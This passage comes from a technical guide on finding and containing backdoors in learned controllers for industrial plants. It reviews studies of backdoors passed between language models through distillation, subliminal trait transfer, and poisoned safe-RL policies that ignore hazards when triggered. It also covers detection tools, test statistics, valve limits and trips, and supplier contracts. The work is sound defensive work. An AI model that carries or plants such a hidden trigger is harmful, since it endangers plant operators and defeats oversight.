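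The operator also has to control where the inputs used for copying come from. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) passed a backdoor from one language model to a clean one with an attack success rate of up to 70%, when only 3% of the training samples contained the backdoor. Ten such samples produced a 67% success rate after 16 passes through the data. In this form of distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores them. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) points out that the attacker therefore needs to supply only triggered prompts, with no examples of the bad behaviour.

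For the tank, the inputs used to copy the controller should come from the plant's own instruments, not from a vendor's sample file. Engineers should not generate random readings and keep adding to them those on which teacher and student disagree most, because that would find the trigger and teach it to the student. The disagreements are still worth examining, since a sharp one may be caused by the backdoor.

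The student's starting weights also affect whether the backdoor survives. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) compares three starting points for copying image models. A student that starts from the tampered model is unlikely to lose the backdoor, while one that starts from random weights is safer but may perform worse. The third option is a compromise in which the student is first trained briefly on a small clean dataset. A plant could build that dataset from logs of manual operation or of its old PID loops.

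Sharing starting weights has a less obvious danger, called subliminal learning, in which a student model learns a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a language model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a second copy of the same base model on number sequences the first had generated. The sequences contained no names or French, yet the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The effect also occurs in small networks. In a handwritten-digit experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a student with its teacher's starting weights acquired a trait by copying only extra outputs that are not used to recognize digits.

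Random starting weights may not rule this out. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences can pass between language models with different starting weights and even different architectures. A tank policy that outputs a single valve command has much less capacity to transmit such a trait than a language model that outputs probabilities over thousands of words. It is still sensible to copy only the policy output that the plant uses.

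The main drawback of copying is poorer control. A month of readings taken once a second gives 2.6 million examples, but nearly all of them may be at levels close to 2 m. A small error in the copy can move the tank to a level that never appeared in the logs, where the student's commands are unreliable. For rare events such as a stopped pump, engineers can take the correct command from the operating procedure or the old controller. This also avoids querying the vendor's policy under the unusual conditions in which a backdoor is most likely to activate.

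### BIRD, SHINE and Plan2Cleanse

An operator who keeps the vendor's weights can search them for a backdoor. Researchers have built three main tools for this in reinforcement-learning policies, each with different requirements.

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) relies on the observation that many attackers plant a backdoor by giving the policy a very high false reward for the target action. This also distorts the value network, a second network that estimates future reward during training. BIRD searches for a small change to the policy's inputs that makes the value network predict a high reward, then runs the policy with that change in a clean simulator. If the real reward collapses, BIRD classifies the policy as backdoored and treats the input change as the recovered trigger. To repair the policy, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to this trigger and retrains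 the policy with the trigger present, while keeping its behaviour without the trigger close to the original.

The experiments also included ordinary fine-tuning in the clean simulator, which many operators would do. Scores are game points, except in the last two rows, which show the share of contests won.

| Task | No trigger, before repair | Trigger, before repair | Trigger, after clean fine-tuning | Trigger, after BIRD |
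|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
| Q*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| Team combat (QMIX) | 74.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70.9% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |

Clean fine-tuning restored almost none of the lost performance, but it took place in the same simulated environment and so probably changed the policies little. BIRD restored most of it, and *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a later defence, also obtained good results with BIRD. But BIRD depends on a value network that carries traces of the false reward. A vendor may ship only the policy, or an attacker could supply a clean value network with it. Daze, the attack hidden in a simulator, never changes the reward, so BIRD would have much less to detect.

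*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of runs that went badly to find the moments that mattered most and the inputs that drove the policy's actions then. It treats those inputs as the trigger and retrains the policy against them. In Space Invaders, this raised the score when the trigger appeared from 108 to 833. Even plain retraining in the contaminated environment raised it to 639, because the trigger appeared during training with the correct reward. That result contrasts sharply with the clean fine-tuning above, although the two studies' set-ups differ.

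SHINE worked with as few as 20 failed runs. Losing a game 20 times does no harm, but at a plant each failure could be an overflow, and the operator would still have to recognize that the policy caused it. Plan2Cleanse reports failing to match SHINE's published scores, even with the official code and after correspondence with SHINE's first author. Vyas and colleagues did get SHINE to work against an older attack, but InfrectroRL evaded both SHINE and BIRD.

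*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers without access to the policy's weights. It treats the search as a planning problem and uses Monte Carlo tree search. The method tries sequences of inputs in a simulator, records how badly the policy does after each, and spends most of its later attempts extending the most damaging ones. It counts a sequence as a trigger if replaying it causes the failure again.

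In two simulated contests between walking robots, the search found a trigger in 99.7% and 94.6% of attempts. In the hardest version of a simulated mobile network, where the policy responded to its trigger only rarely, the search found one in 73.5% of attempts, compared with 12.1% for PolicyCleanse, the earlier method. It found no triggers in untampered policies.

Plan2Cleanse can also protect a running policy. When an input comes close to a known trigger, the method simulates several alternative actions a few steps ahead and substitutes the best. In one robot contest this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, but in the other the win rate reached only 31.3%, below PolicyCleanse's 40.3%. Each substitution in the mobile network took about 26 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for a slow process like the tank.

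| Defence | What it needs | Where it worked | What a plant would struggle to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Weights, value network, clean simulator | Atari games, simulated contests and team combat | A value network that still carries the attacker's false reward |
| SHINE | Recorded failures that the trigger caused, weights to retrain | Atari games, simulated contests and team combat | About 20 such failures |
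| Plan2Cleanse | The policy's answers, a simulator that can restart from any state, a score for harm | Simulated contests, a simulated mobile network, two Atari games | A simulator that stays accurate during upsets |

Plan2Cleanse requires the least that a plant would not already have. Many plants could build a simulator, and the harm score for the tank could be as simple as distance from 2 m. The search looks for triggers by following increases in harm, so it works better when part of a trigger already makes the policy a little worse. If nothing happens until the pattern is complete, the search is close to guessing, and the Plan2Cleanse paper acknowledges that the method can miss rare triggers.

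An operator may be able to check a very small policy by testing a grid of input combinations. If the tank's policy has no memory and reads three sensors, dividing each sensor's range into 100 steps gives a million combinations. A computer can test these in minutes, and an engineer can then look for sudden jumps in the valve command. This check is impossible for a policy that uses the last ten readings from each sensor, because it has 30 inputs and 10^60 combinations.

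### A persistence trial

A persistence trial measures how the planned adaptation affects a hidden behaviour that the operator has deliberately added. Engineers train a marker into a copy of the policy that is isolated from the plant. The marker is a harmless response to an artificial pattern that only the test software can produce. For the tank, the marker might open the simulated valve ten percentage points wider than normal.

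They also prepare a matched clean control, which gets the same extra training without the marker. Both copies then go through the planned adaptation, with identical data and settings. Before and after, the engineers feed each copy the same test readings with and without the pattern, and measure how far the pattern moves the valve command. The results might look like this:

| | Marked copy | Clean control |
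|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 10.0 points | 0.2 points |
| After adaptation | 7.0 points | 0.3 points |

persistence = (7.0 − 0.3) ÷ (10.0 − 0.2) = 68%

Zhan and colleagues' test data is a good model. They paired every triggered case with a clean one, and drew the pairs from 134 software tasks, separate from the 2,304 they used to insert the backdoor and the 3,295 they used for the customer's fine-tuning. On a plant, this means testing on days whose logs were not used to insert the marker or adapt the controller.

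The trial uses computing time but no plant time, so an operator can run it for several rows of the ladder to see which adaptation is worth doing. However, the operator needs trainable weights, which a subscription may not provide.

A marker that survives is strong evidence that the planned adaptation can't be relied on to remove backdoors. Its disappearance is weaker evidence that the adaptation does remove them, because the operator planted the marker by ordinary training and an attacker may have prepared a more durable backdoor, as PersistBD did for software agents. Ordinary training may also put the marker in the weights that fine-tuning changes most. Engineers can reduce this bias by repeating the trial with the marker confined to different layers, but they can't eliminate it.

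### How many trials are enough

Suppose the adapted controller passes 300 tests without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the question is how high it could be before 300 straight passes became implausible. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

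For n = 300 the limit is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the operator would then need about 475 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back below 1%. A small test can show no errors even when the true error rate is significant. The detector in *TMT* raised no false alarms on a real robot arm, but the percentages reported for its rivals imply only about 60 normal runs. Its true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as 4.9%, which would mean 24 needless stops in a day of 500 jobs.

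The limit applies only to conditions like those tested. Three hundred runs from the same quiet week provide little more evidence than one run, and none about how the controller behaves during a start-up. They also provide little evidence about how it responds to a trigger that never appeared. If the trigger turned up by chance in one reading in a million, 300 runs of 1,000 readings each would have only a 26% chance of including it.

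In a persistence trial, the number of training runs matters as well as the number of tests. The operator can't test for the marker in the policy that goes into service, because that policy was never marked. The trial must therefore show that adaptation reliably removes the marker, and each adaptation run counts as one attempt. If adaptation removed the marker in five runs out of five, it could still fail in up to 45% of future runs. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 successes in a row, which is practical for a tank policy but perhaps not for a large robot model.

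### How a test can mislead

Even a test with enough runs can give the wrong answer:

- Judging by clean performance alone. After clean fine-tuning, BIRD's backdoored Breakout policies scored 317 without the trigger, slightly better than before, but only 10.6 with it. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, likewise found that policies trained to imitate slightly poisoned demonstrations performed almost normally until the trigger appeared.
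- Averaging over action dimensions. One of the attacks in *TMT* makes a robot open its gripper while the rest of the arm may move normally. If one of seven commands moves by 70 points and the others stay put, the average change is only 10. Engineers should report the largest change in each output.
- Testing only under easy conditions. Plan2Cleanse found triggers less often when phones were close to a base station, because the strong signal hid the damage. On the tank, a trigger that opens the valve fully for 60 seconds adds 0.3 m. This looks harmless from 2.0 m but reaches the 3 m trip from 2.8 m.
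- Testing only the trigger that a search recovered. When BIRD's developers retrained policies against the recovered trigger without resetting any neurons, the policies learned to resist that trigger but often remained vulnerable to the real one. In Q*bert they still scored zero with the real trigger.
- Looking only for abnormal readings. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studied triggers that lie within the normal range of observations, which a range check would pass.
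- Trusting a detector's ranking score. On one robot attack, the STRIP detector had an AUC of 0.94, which looks excellent. At the alarm threshold set beforehand on normal runs, it caught 4% of the triggered runs.

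## Setting the conditions for putting the controller into service

A controller can pass every test an operator can feasibly run and still contain a backdoor, so the conditions for putting it into service should assume that one remains. They should be based on how much harm the policy could do before something stops it. Engineers can calculate this without knowing the trigger, because it depends on which commands the surrounding equipment allows from the policy.

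### Limits on the valve

If a backdoor opens the tank's inflow valve fully, the level climbs from 2 m to the 3 m trip in 200 seconds. If the plant's control system accepts only commands between 8 and 12 litres a second, 20% either side of the normal 10, the tank gains at most 2 litres a second and the climb takes at least 1,000 seconds.

If an alarm sounds at 2.2 m, operators have 160 seconds before the trip when the valve is fully open and 800 seconds when it is limited. Process engineers often allow about ten minutes for someone to notice an alarm, find the cause and act, so only the limited valve leaves enough time.

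Engineers can also limit how fast the command changes. The table assumes a rate limit of 0.1 litres a second per second, so the inflow takes 100 seconds to rise from 10 to 20 litres a second.

| Limits on the policy's command | Level rise from a 10-second trigger | Time from 2 m to 3 m under a lasting trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cm | 200 seconds |
| Rate only | 0.5 cm | 250 seconds |
| Range only (8 to 12 litres a second) | 1 cm | 1,000 seconds |
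| Both | 0.5 cm | 1,010 seconds |

The rate limit removes nine-tenths of the effect of a brief trigger but delays the effect of a lasting one by only 50 seconds. The range limit helps against both.

A badly chosen limit can itself create a hazard. If the pump that draws liquid from the tank stops, a valve that is not allowed to go below 8 litres a second fills the tank to 3 m in 250 seconds, whereas an unrestricted policy could have shut the valve. If demand rises to 15 litres a second, a valve capped at 12 lets the tank run dry in about 22 minutes.

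One remedy is to restrict the valve's opening but not its closing, but a backdoor could then shut the valve and empty the tank. Another is to centre the permitted range on the measured outflow, but anyone who can falsify that measurement can then move the limits. The choice depends on whether an overflow or an empty tank would do more harm.

The problem is easier if the policy only sends setpoints to a PID loop. If the loop works and rejects setpoints outside 1.9 to 2.1 m, a backdoor can move the level only 10 cm from the midpoint.

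The limits should be set in the plant's own control system, where the vendor's remote connection can't change them. That system should also raise an alarm when the policy's commands keep exceeding the limits. If a backdoor commanded the valve to open fully, the command would exceed the upper limit for as long as the trigger lasted, and operators could see that well before the level became dangerous.

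### The trip and the fallback controller

The 3 m trip protects the tank only if it is independent of the controller. Suppose someone activates the backdoor by writing false values into the control system, including a level of 2 m. The reading stays at 2 m while the real level rises, so a trip that uses the same level transmitter would never act. A separate float switch, with its own wiring and shut-off valve, would still close the inflow. The assessor should trace each trip from sensor to valve and note every part it shares with the controller, including any network through which a vendor can log in.

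A trip also stops production, which may be what the attacker wants. A backdoor that trips the plant twice a week could cost the operator a lot of money without doing any physical damage. The plant therefore needs a way to keep running without the policy.

A fallback controller, usually the old PID loop, can take over from the policy. On the tank, it could do so if the level leaves the range from 1.8 to 2.2 m, if the policy's command stays at a limit for a full minute, if a sensor fails, or if an operator presses a button. While the policy is running the tank, the PID loop should track the actual valve position so that the valve doesn't jump at the handover.

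In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional systems. They also advise caution with AI that directly influences control of operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

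Some plants have no good fallback. At ENEOS the alternative to the policy is an operator adjusting the valves by hand, a skill people lose if they don't use it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, reported that only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The survey covers industrial operators in general, but users of learned controllers are unlikely to do better. Hubei Xingrui would have few people to take over after its reported staff cuts.

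An operator who can't run the plant without the policy will hesitate to switch it off on suspicion of a backdoor. A sensible condition for service is therefore a yearly rehearsal in which the plant runs on the fallback for several days and the operators record what goes wrong.

### Harm inside the permitted range

Limits and trips don't stop a policy that does slow damage within the rules. Such a policy could swing the tank's valve between 8 and 12 litres a second, spending ten seconds at each. The level would move by only 1 cm, but the valve would go through 4,320 full cycles a day and wear out early. Counting valve movements would reveal the problem.

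Lost efficiency is harder to detect. Suppose a backdoor in a column's controller raises energy use by 1%, and daily energy use normally varies by about 3%. An operator could alternate the policy with the fallback controller and compare the two, but would need about 140 days on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 95% confidence level. If the backdoor acted only occasionally, the test would take far longer.

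An ordinary attacker has little reason to plant a backdoor that wastes 1% of a plant's energy, but a competitor might, and a supplier of spare parts might profit from one that wears out valves. Narrower limits reduce the possible loss, but they also make a learned controller less worth buying, since much of its benefit comes from moves the old controller would not have made.

### Safety rules learned in training

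A vendor may argue that outside limits are unnecessary because the policy learned to respect safety limits through safe reinforcement learning. In this method, the policy receives a reward for doing its job and a penalty whenever it enters a forbidden state, and the algorithm tries to keep the average penalty below a set figure. On the tank, each second above 2.5 m might add one penalty point.

In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in policies of this kind. Three types of simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazard zones and keeping the average cost per run below 25. The backdoored policy behaved like a safe one until the trigger appeared, and then like one that had learned to ignore hazards. The table gives average costs for one of the three training algorithms at one of the five attack strengths.

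| Robot | Untampered policy: without → with trigger | Backdoored policy: without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 22.6 → 22.6 | 18.6 → 37.8 |
| Point | 28.2 → 31.4 | 24.9 → 48.1 |
| Ant | 22.2 → 24.6 | 21.0 → 29.3 |

Of the 45 combinations of robot, algorithm and attack strength, 40 met both of the study's criteria. In those 40, the policy kept to the limit without the trigger and exceeded it with the trigger, and its reward was no lower when the trigger was present.

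Without the trigger, only one of the 45 tampered policies exceeded the limit, compared with four of the nine untampered ones. An assessor who compared average safety costs would have preferred the tampered product. The trigger also raised the reward in 44 of 45 cases, because the robot reaches its goal more efficiently when it ignores hazards. In a plant, a dashboard that tracked only output might show an improvement while the backdoor was active.

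The training constraint limits only the average cost across runs, whereas a trip at 3 m acts in every run. In many settings the cost varied between runs by as much as the average itself, so even policies that met the limit must have exceeded it in many individual runs.

*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2024) describes an attack on a stricter method, in which engineers write safety rules such as "always stay at least this far from a hazard" in a formal language and the reward measures how well each run satisfies them. The attacker interfered with 0.5% to 2% of the training steps in four simulated tasks. In one setting, at 2%, the policy broke a safety rule in 60% of runs when triggered. The paper identifies an untrustworthy third-party simulator as a practical route for the attack.

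One version of their backdoor needs no false readings, because it activates whenever the system comes close to danger. On the tank, it might wait until the level reached 2.8 m for some ordinary reason and then open the valve fully. The trip would follow in 40 seconds, or in 200 seconds with the range limit.

Both studies used simple simulated robots, and neither paper's main experiments tested whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning. They still show that safety limits belong in the plant's control system, where a range check has no weights to tamper with. A safety rule that a policy has learned is stored in the same weights as a backdoor, and anyone who can change those weights can make the rule apply only under certain conditions. Jiang and colleagues suggest recovery mechanisms that use a separate model of the system and trustworthy past readings to bring it back to a safe state.

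### What to require of each supplier

Limits on the controller cap the harm it can do, and contract terms make tampering harder to carry out and easier to trace, though each term leaves some gap. The earlier table of parties shows whom to ask for these terms.

| Requirement | Mainly from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the model's origin and training | Base-model developer, through the vendor | Whether the record is true |
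| Signed files, with hashes sent by a separate route | Vendor | Tampering before the signature |
| Notice before any change to weights, code or limits | Vendor, integrator | Changes the supplier doesn't know about |
| Remote sessions that only the operator can open | Vendor, remote-maintenance provider | What the supplier does during a session |
| Support for re-testing after each update | Vendor, integrator | Triggers too rare for the tests |
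| Access for an outside assessor | Vendor, base-model developer | Backdoors that current methods miss |
| Liability for the file as delivered | Vendor, integrator | Losses larger than the supplier can pay |

The training record should name the base model, the data sources, the simulator, the training code versions, and the people who could change the saved weights. Standard formats exist for most of this. Garberding (2026), in a set of lecture slides, describes CycloneDX ML-BOM, a parts list for machine-learning models that covers the architecture, the training configuration and references to the datasets. An ordinary software bill of materials lists programs and libraries, and CISA notes that its minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. A buyer who asks only for this list may therefore learn nothing about the training data.

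A valid signature doesn't show that the contents are harmless, as the BO Team break-in showed. Ampyx Cyber's *OT Supply Chain Trust* also cites the SolarWinds attack, in which the vendor's own build system compiled and signed the harmful update. The operator should still demand signatures, because they protect against tampering by anyone who handles the file after signing.

The contract terms on updates need the most detail. If the vendor combines security fixes and new weights in one package, the operator must either leave a known vulnerability unpatched or accept an untested policy. The contract should require separate packages, so that the operator can install a fix at once and hold back new weights until they are tested.

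The conditions for service should also limit how often the vendor sends new weights. If the operator gives each version even a four-week trial before it acts alone, monthly releases will keep the controller on trial almost constantly. One release a year, timed for the maintenance shutdown, leaves time to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests that the first version had to pass.

CISA and its partners would add other terms:

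- The vendor should tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can take inappropriate action, even where this isn't a conventional software vulnerability.
- The operator should control the conditions under which AI features are switched on or off.
- The operator should ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud.
- The plant should push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing access into the plant's network.

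The last two are difficult to reconcile with a subscription in which the vendor's servers send commands back to the plant.

An integrator that does the fine-tuning should hand over the data, the settings, and the policy files from before and after. Without these, the operator can't repeat the fine-tuning or find out later at which stage a backdoor appeared.

Fine-tuning mixes both sides' changes in the weights, so a workable division of liability makes the vendor responsible for the delivered file and whoever did the fine-tuning responsible for the data and settings. This requires a third party to hold a sealed copy of the delivered file, because a backdoor found in that copy came from the vendor's side. Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at roughly the price paid, which may be tiny compared with the cost of an overflow, so the operator should negotiate the cap along with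 the division of liability.

### Which rules apply, and to whom

A supplier may already be bound to some of these terms. The main rules bind different parties, and none was written mainly for trained weights.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Edition or dates | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners' AI principles | Nobody; advice to operators of critical infrastructure | 3 December 2025 | Covers AI models and their supply chain, without a specific test for weights |
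| IEC 62443-2-4 | Integrators and maintenance firms, where a contract requires it | Second edition, 2023 | Not specifically |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Product developers, where a contract or certificate requires it | 2018 | Not specifically |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of digital products sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most duties from 11 December 2027 | Probably, inside a product; unclear if sold alone |
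| NIS2 | Essential and important organizations in the EU, through national laws | Adopted 2022 | Through the duty to assess suppliers |
| NERC CIP-013 | Electric utilities on the North American bulk grid, for their medium- and high-impact systems | Version 2, October 2022 | Requires checks on software; doesn't mention weights |

The two IEC standards are international and voluntary. Part 2-4 lists the security capabilities that a buyer can demand from firms that integrate and maintain control systems, including how they handle remote access. Part 4-1 describes how a manufacturer should develop products securely, including controls on file integrity and on components from other suppliers. Those controls could reasonably cover weights and base models, but a vendor can hold a certificate without anyone having examined its training data. The contract should therefore state that the controls apply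 to weights, and it should name the edition because standards bodies revise these texts.

CIP-013 applies to utilities, not their vendors. A utility must have a procurement plan that covers notice of vendor security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, checks that software is genuine and unaltered, and control of vendors' remote access. The standard does not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts.

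The Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest, because it puts duties on the seller. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an independent site's copy of the regulation, gives the definition that matters here, under which software is the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". A file of weights consists of numbers, and the opening articles, which set the scope and definitions, don't mention it. The chip maker's guide Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles* appears to read "software" as instructions in a programming language, which would leave weights out. Garberding takes AI systems to be products under the Act. How it applies to a policy probably depends on the form of delivery:

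- A box with the policy installed is a product, and the weights are part of what the manufacturer must assess.
- A file of weights sold alone is a doubtful case.
- A service that runs on the vendor's computers is mostly outside the Act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance of July 2026. But the remote part counts if the manufacturer developed it and the product can't perform one of its functions without it.

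The guidance also affects fine-tuning, because someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product becomes its manufacturer under the Act. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. An integrator that fine-tunes controllers and sells them on should check whether its changes are substantial. An operator that fine-tunes a controller for its own plant probably doesn't take on a manufacturer's duties, because those duties concern products supplied to others.

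The same test applies to the vendor's updates, so a vendor could replace every weight in a policy without a new assessment if the intended purpose, the security risk and compliance stay the same. The Act therefore does not replace a contract term covering notice of updates and re-testing.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) lists the deadlines for an exploited vulnerability: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says this duty also covers products already on the market. A break-in at a vendor that altered its release files would probably count as a severe incident.

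Most of the Act's other duties won't apply to a controller sold before December 2027. Orrick explains that even if such a product is substantially modified, no one has to bring all of it into compliance. The guidance isn't binding, and as of July 2026 the EU had not yet formally listed any technical standard that manufacturers could follow to show compliance. How the Act overlaps with the EU's AI Act also remains unclear. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the drafters of guidance on the overlap had compiled an initial list of questions.

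According to Ampyx Cyber's summary, NIS2 requires the operator to manage security in its relationships with direct suppliers and to take account of the quality of their products and security practices. It sets no requirements for the products themselves, a gap acknowledged in a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act (springlex, 2024). An operator under NIS2 could reasonably treat the training record and the access terms as part of its supplier assessment, and in Germany an auditor may ask how it carried out that assessment. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a wider framework for supply-chain security in NIS2 sectors such as energy. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in October.

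None of these rules automatically protects every plant. A chemical works in Texas is outside NIS2 and CIP-013, and the CISA principles are optional. The plant may still benefit if its vendor also sells in Europe and builds one version for both markets. In the United States, pressure for binding rules has so far centred on the government's own equipment. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reported that a coalition was urging CISA to issue a binding directive for federal agencies.

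### The vendor's case for secrecy

Vendors have good reasons to refuse some of these demands. A base model may contain information from dozens of customers' plants, and those customers did not agree to let a competitor's assessor examine it. CISA and its partners warn that process data used in training may persist in a model in statistical form, and that such data can reveal how a plant behaves. An operator who demands full access to the vendor's training data may not want the next customer to have the same access to its own.

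Copying is another concern, because the distillation that helps an operator remove a backdoor also produces a free copy of the product. Vendors can also argue that published weights make it easier for outsiders to search for inputs that cause a failure, even if there is no backdoor.

The operator needs evidence about the policy, and much of that evidence doesn't require handing over the training recipe. Several compromises are possible:

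- An independent laboratory examines the weights and the training record under a confidentiality agreement, and gives the operator only its findings.
- The vendor runs tests that the operator has designed, on a file whose hash matches the delivered one, while an outside witness watches.
- The vendor stores the training record and the weights with a third party, who opens them only after an accident or a dispute.
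- The contract allows copying for use at one site and forbids resale.

A clean laboratory report has limited value because scans can miss a backdoor. Storage with a third party does not detect backdoors in advance, but it makes planting one riskier for anyone at the vendor because the evidence will still exist.

The access an operator insists on should depend on how much the policy can do. If the policy only adjusts the tank's setpoint between 1.9 and 2.1 m, and a separate float switch and a working PID loop back it up, witnessed tests and a stored copy are probably enough. If it drives the valve directly over its full range and the plant has no rehearsed fallback, the operator should insist that an outside assessor be able to fine-tune and test the actual weights. If the vendor refuses, the operator can still buy the policy if the vendor accepts narrower limits on what it controls.
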